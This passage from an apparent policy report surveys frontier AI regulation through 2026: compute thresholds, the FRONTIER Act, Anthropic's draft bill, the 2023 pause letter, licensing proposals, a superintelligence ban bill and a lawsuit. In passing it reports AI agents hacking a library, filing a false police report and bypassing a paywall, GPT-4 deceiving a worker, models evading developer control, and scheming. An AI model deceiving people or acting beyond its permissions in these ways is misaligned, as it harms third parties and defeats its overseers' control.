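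Its trigger is the familiar one of more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. (The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) prints the figure as ten times 26, which would cover any model trained with more than 260 operations.) The heavier duties depend on the developer's size over the previous three years, and a developer must meet both financial tests:

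| | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also an assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending test suits an industry where companies spend heavily before they earn much. A developer with revenue of $100 million over three years and spending of $2 billion would count as large under this bill but not under California's SB 53, which requires revenue of more than $500 million in one year.

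Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework would have to explain how the developer decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, whereas SB 53 leaves their content to the developer.

*Independent verification organisations* licensed by the department would assess very large developers. To get a licence, an organisation must show that it is independent of the industry and submit a plan of its methods. It can lose the licence if its methods become obsolete, or if models it verified turn out to be inadequately safeguarded and it had not warned of the problem. The models themselves would not need a licence. The standard for assessing developers is vague, because it accepts a developer's safeguards if the model's expected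 benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to calculate either.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident is much wider than California's. It includes loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorised access to its weights, even if no one is injured. The Hugging Face breach would very probably have qualified if one of the models was above the compute threshold.

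The bill's weak point is that the department can raise that threshold but not lower it. The department must review the threshold at least every two years and take better algorithms into account. If Anthropic can already build frontier models with less than 10^26 operations, only Congress could lower the threshold to cover them.

The bill also defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is present or impending, separately from the catastrophic risks that a framework must address. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte says the bill would set one national standard for how developers disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks, so that they do not face different rules in each state. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and referrals.

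### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying that the draft represents policies Anthropic had advocated since June. The draft may therefore use the compute threshold of 10^25 that Anthropic has proposed since June. The June proposals, summarised in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require developers to publish test results, safety frameworks and regular risk reports, and to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator.

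Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Developers could pay them if the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the draft would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. A federal judge, not the department, would decide, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

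Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second claim depends on whether the June letter was lawful. If it was, the department can already act within hours and without a judge, and the draft would take that power away. If the letter exceeded the department's authority, the draft would give the government a new power.

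The word "imminent" is a problem either way, because a capability test can show that a model could help somebody make a weapon, but rarely that anyone is about to do so. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, the June action against its models would have fallen far short of this standard. On the day of that action, the company said government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. A judge would make the process fair, but the government might seldom be able to use it with the bar this high.

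The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the draft as a whole angered safety advocates, who said it would make dangerous models harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite part of it.

### Discretion and published triggers

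The June letter shows that officials could act on a weakness discovered after release, without knowing how much compute Anthropic had used. The laws in California and New York would at most have required a report. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* supports the order on related grounds, arguing that a government test of what models can do is a firmer basis for reviewing them than Biden's 2023 order was.

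The drawbacks were also serious. Anthropic could not have known in advance that officials would act on a narrow jailbreak, and other developers cannot learn from the case what would prompt officials to act again. The public cannot tell whether officials averted a serious danger or overreacted to a minor one, or why they took no action against GPT-5.5 if it could do the same things.

Most of these problems come from secrecy rather than from judging models individually. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep their hacking tests classified but publish a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department could add a technical definition of the models of concern to its published list of controlled exports. Developers might stay just below a public screen, as chip manufacturers could with the 2022 limits, but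 officials could still test such a model if they had a specific reason for concern.

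## The demands that did not become duties: pauses, licences and limits on racing

In the spring of 2023, researchers and executives asked for a halt to the largest AI training runs, a federal agency to license them, and a worldwide effort to prevent human extinction. These were the most prominent calls for AI regulation at the time, and they had little to do with compute thresholds, capability tests or incident reports. No legislature enacted any of these demands as stated, although the laws that did pass include parts of them.

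### "More powerful than GPT-4"

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and more than 30,000 other people eventually signed. They called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

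Nobody could have enforced the letter's limit. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, so neither a competitor nor an official could tell whether a planned model would be more powerful than GPT-4. The letter also left open whether power meant compute, test scores or something else. Even if a government had obtained OpenAI's compute figure, probably about 2 × 10^25 operations, and made it the ceiling, a developer with better methods could have built a stronger model below it.

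The letter exempted other AI research, which limits what a short pause can achieve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, six months of research cuts it by a factor of about 1.7. A laboratory that waited could train the postponed model with less than 60 per cent of the original compute, and could buy more chips during the pause. The delay is therefore useful only if people use it to make AI safer. The signatories wanted laboratories and outside experts to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit.

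Their longer-term proposals were more practical than the pause. They asked for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

### What an enforceable pause would need

Later advocates tried to fix the trigger for a pause. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that would block training runs above a set number of operations. They rejected tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger because such tests miss failures nobody has thought of. They would use broad capability tests only to adjust the limit, lowering it when a model matched the previous best with less compute.

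They compared enforcement to income tax. A tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold the money before paying wages, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. The equivalents for AI are a legal limit on training, controls on chips that prevent runs above that limit, and inspections of computing logs and supply chains. The 2023 letter included a rough version of the limit and called for verification without proposing a method.

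A lasting halt would require much more than a limit. *The Closing Window* describes a plan in which governments would move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The restriction on research is the most intrusive part, but without it the computation needed to train a given ability could fall quickly. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the fastest rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.8 × 10^22 after two years, less than a tenth of what GPT-3 used.

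Smaller training runs are also easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. On Jack Clark's 2024 assumptions, 10,000 H100s take 145 days to perform 10^26 operations, the US threshold. A data centre just under ten megawatts could therefore escape satellite detection and break a ban set at that threshold in about five months, unless sales records or a whistleblower exposed it.

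### The licensing agency and the statement on extinction

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023 that a new agency license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and have the power to revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards, with tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits. When senators asked what should trigger the licence requirement, he described a choice that regulators have faced ever since. He said that an amount of compute would be the easiest to define, but that he would prefer a capability, such as being able to help create new biological agents.

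Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement did not specify who should be regulated, what would trigger the rules, what they would require or how compliance would be checked. It was short so that people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. It succeeded in getting attention, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September.

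| Demand of 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A pause on the largest training runs | No law requires one, and Anthropic has withdrawn its conditional promise to pause |
| A licensing agency | None exists, though two Anthropic models needed an export licence for 18 days in June 2026 |
| Tracking of large training runs | The US reporting duty lasted from 2023 to 2025, and developers must notify the EU above 10^25 operations |
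| Independent audits | Illinois has enacted them for large developers |
| Liability for harm | Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025 |
| Priority for extinction risk | Several laws address catastrophic risk or loss of control, but mostly through disclosure |

Anderljung and colleagues also discussed licences in July 2023 but worried that they could concentrate power. That September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the hearing where Altman testified, published a framework that included a licensing body. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed a federal testing programme instead of a licence, but Congress has not passed it. The programme would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket, a site that summarises bills. A developer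 that deployed such a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

Altman changed his position too. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

### What the three measures capture poorly

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, called in September 2026 for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Presidents Trump and Xi to "end the reckless competition", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Trump told the United Nations the same month that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A compute threshold applies to each developer separately, and a developer's duties are the same whether it is years ahead of its rivals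 or a week behind them. Some effects of racing can still be measured. The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had given testers days to examine new models, after once allowing months. A duty to disclose how much time outside evaluators received could have made this visible to the public, but California's legislators cut it.

Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), from a November 2026 lawsuit against AI companies, gives several examples of loss of control that injured nobody. It alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. None of these would clearly be reportable under California's SB 53. The Blumenthal–Hawley bill has a broader definition that includes loss of control, scheming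 by a model, and attempts at either. Legislators can therefore write the concern into a reporting duty, though somebody would still have to decide what counts as scheming.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, such as an abrupt takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative risk. In the accumulative case, manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations each weaken society a little and worsen the others. Eventually a shock that people could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

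SB 53 cannot address accumulative harm because its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident. The EU defines systemic risk more broadly, but its duties still fall on one developer and one model at a time. Accumulative harm may come from hundreds of products, none of them dangerous alone, so a regulator would have to watch trends such as fraud losses or trust in elections and work out how much AI contributed. A statistical office is better suited to that work than a law about developers. The hypothesis that such harms build up to a collapse is also difficult to test before the collapse happens, which makes it a weak basis for restricting any particular company.

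**Harms already occurring.** Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose research the pause letter cited, published a reply within days. They argued that talk of powerful future minds distracted from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data, label synthetic content and be accountable for what their products do. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made a similar case in 2026, blaming the lack of federal law for AI surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office.

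These harms are much easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. NIST had measured bias in face recognition by 2019, and electricity bills already record the cost of power. The EU wrote rules for uses such as hiring, but in 2026 it postponed them while the rules on the largest models took effect. Critics can fairly say that policymakers chose this order of priorities.

**Agents built on small or open models.** In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) considered a University of Toronto experiment even more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. It showed that publicly available models on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No frontier developer would see such an attack, because a downloaded model can run without contacting the company that trained it.

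Matias and Zhang would look at an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which people use it. They also want reports from the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. An inspector can check some of this, such as whether an agent may spend money, run code or send messages. But people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, so a rule would need a further filter, such as the number of users or the systems an agent can reach. The rule would also do little to stop attackers who ignore it.

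### Why compute, tests and reports won

One explanation is that lawmakers chose what they could measure. The best evidence is that people with much stronger aims also chose compute as the trigger, including Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want to stop dangerous training runs altogether. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that a capability-based rule would be more direct, but points out that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even release.

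The fact that compute can be measured explains why laws used it as a threshold much better than it explains what they required above that threshold. A legislature can require a licence for models trained with more than 10^26 operations as easily as it can require a report, and the US export rule of January 2025 did require a licence to export the weights of such models. SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably risky releases above nearly the same threshold. There must be another reason why most of the duties that survived were light.

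Industry lobbying is the most obvious possible reason these demands did not become duties. *Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. Business groups opposed both of Wiener's bills, and most of the duties that California's legislators cut would have cost companies money or exposed them to outside checks. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws.

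The sequence of cuts fits this account well but does not prove that lobbying caused each one. Some opponents of licensing had no product to protect. Academics and open-source developers feared that only large companies would get licences, and experts had not agreed on tests for granting them. Companies also disagreed among themselves. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI later asked California to make it stricter. Lobbying probably mattered most in determining how strong each law was, after legislators had chosen its general form.

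Another possible explanation is the influence of a small, well-funded policy network. The figure of 10^26 went from a research paper to Biden's order within four months in 2023, probably through RAND. *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given RAND more than $15 million that year and also paid for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices.

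This is strong evidence about where the number came from but weaker evidence about why officials chose disclosure over the alternatives, because people in overlapping circles also made the demands that failed. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, had received a cryptocurrency donation worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. RAND's Alstott wanted developers to hold back unsafe models, but the order left that out. The network gave officials worked-out proposals, and officials mostly took the less demanding ones. Incident reporting also has separate origins in aviation and in the work of people concerned with everyday AI failures.

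Supporters of the laws have a more flattering explanation, that disclosure was a deliberate first step while the evidence was poor. In 2024, Belfield described how stricter duties could follow. A duty to notify the government of a training run could become a duty to assess its risks, and then a requirement for approval. Reports on data centres could lead to audits and inspections, and a duty to share test results could lead to a regulator deciding whether the model may be released. The California Report also recommended disclosure partly to find out whether stricter rules were necessary.

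None of the laws provides for a move from reporting to stricter duties. SB 53 sets no date or finding that would trigger one, and the federal reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order. Illinois's audits and Newsom's proposals of November 2026 suggest that stricter duties may be following anyway. But Newsom acted after a summer in which AI agents broke into other people's systems, and little suggests that he was responding to companies' disclosures under SB 53.

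### Stronger demands return in 2026

The simplest of the new demands was the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. It would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes the 2023 pause letter, but the bill's trigger is the construction of a data centre rather than the training of a model "more powerful than GPT-4". Inspectors can easily check for construction, but it is only loosely tied to the danger, since companies could keep training more capable models in the data centres they already have.

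Sanders took the opposite approach in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that names the danger directly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before deploying it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that penalties could reach 20 years in prison, and that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support the bill but it has little chance in a Republican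 Congress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) notes that legislators in Britain have a bill with the same aim.

The bill also prohibits systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, so that the ban applies before superintelligence appears. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

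The traits vary a good deal in how well anyone can test for them:

| Trait | Can it be measured? |
|---|---|
| Deceiving humans | Yes, but GPT-4 did it to a TaskRabbit worker in 2023 |
| Helping to design weapons | Partly, though the 2025 laboratory trial with novices could not settle how much models help |
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | Partly, from estimates that depend on how fast research would have gone without AI |
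| Modifying its own functions | Only once somebody defines which changes count |

The bill sets no threshold for any of these traits, so the measurable ones cover models that people already use. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this follows from the sponsors' own statement in September that today's models can automate research and hack into computers. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, but under the text Reason describes, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of the listed traits, even inside a company. The new department could set clearer limits by regulation. Until it did, developers would face criminal penalties under a standard that most current frontier models plausibly fail.

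Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, objects to part of the Sanders-Casar bill because he opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. He still wants an AI agency and would consider a pause lasting several years (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. California's expert report proposed letting the state cap the practice. Principle 22 at Asilomar had already asked for strict controls on self-improving systems in 2017, but there is now an effect to measure. Reason reports that, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's models have been improving at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company uses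 AI in its research.

An estimate like that is too uncertain to be a legal limit, and a developer would know it only after the speed-up had happened. A rule about who directs the research would be easier to check. An auditor could examine a company's records to see whether AI agents start training experiments, choose what to try next or change the training code without a person's approval. Companies could have an employee approve hundreds of experiments a day without reading them, so the rule would have to define what counts as a real decision. Al Ramiah and colleagues' compute limit avoids that problem, but it would miss much of the research, which consists of many small experiments.

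On 12 November 2026 four non-profits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law. In September the Alliance had declined to endorse the Sanders–Casar ban and called for a more measured approach. The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", and Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

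Unlike the 2023 letter, a lawsuit names the parties, and a court can order companies to produce documents and punish them if they disobey an injunction. Like the letter, though, this lawsuit has a weak trigger. The plaintiffs want the court to bar the development or deployment of "more capable systems" and to stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into them, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). A judge would have to decide what a system must be more capable than, and at which tasks. If OpenAI trained a model that was better at mathematics but worse at hacking, each side would have a reasonable argument about whether it counted as more capable.

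The judge could hear experts and settle on a compute limit or a set of tests, which no one could do for the pause letter. But the plaintiffs must first show that building such systems is unlawful or unfair under a general business statute. The companies could answer that California's legislature considered the same danger in 2025 and chose to require disclosure. When Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported on the case the next day, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.
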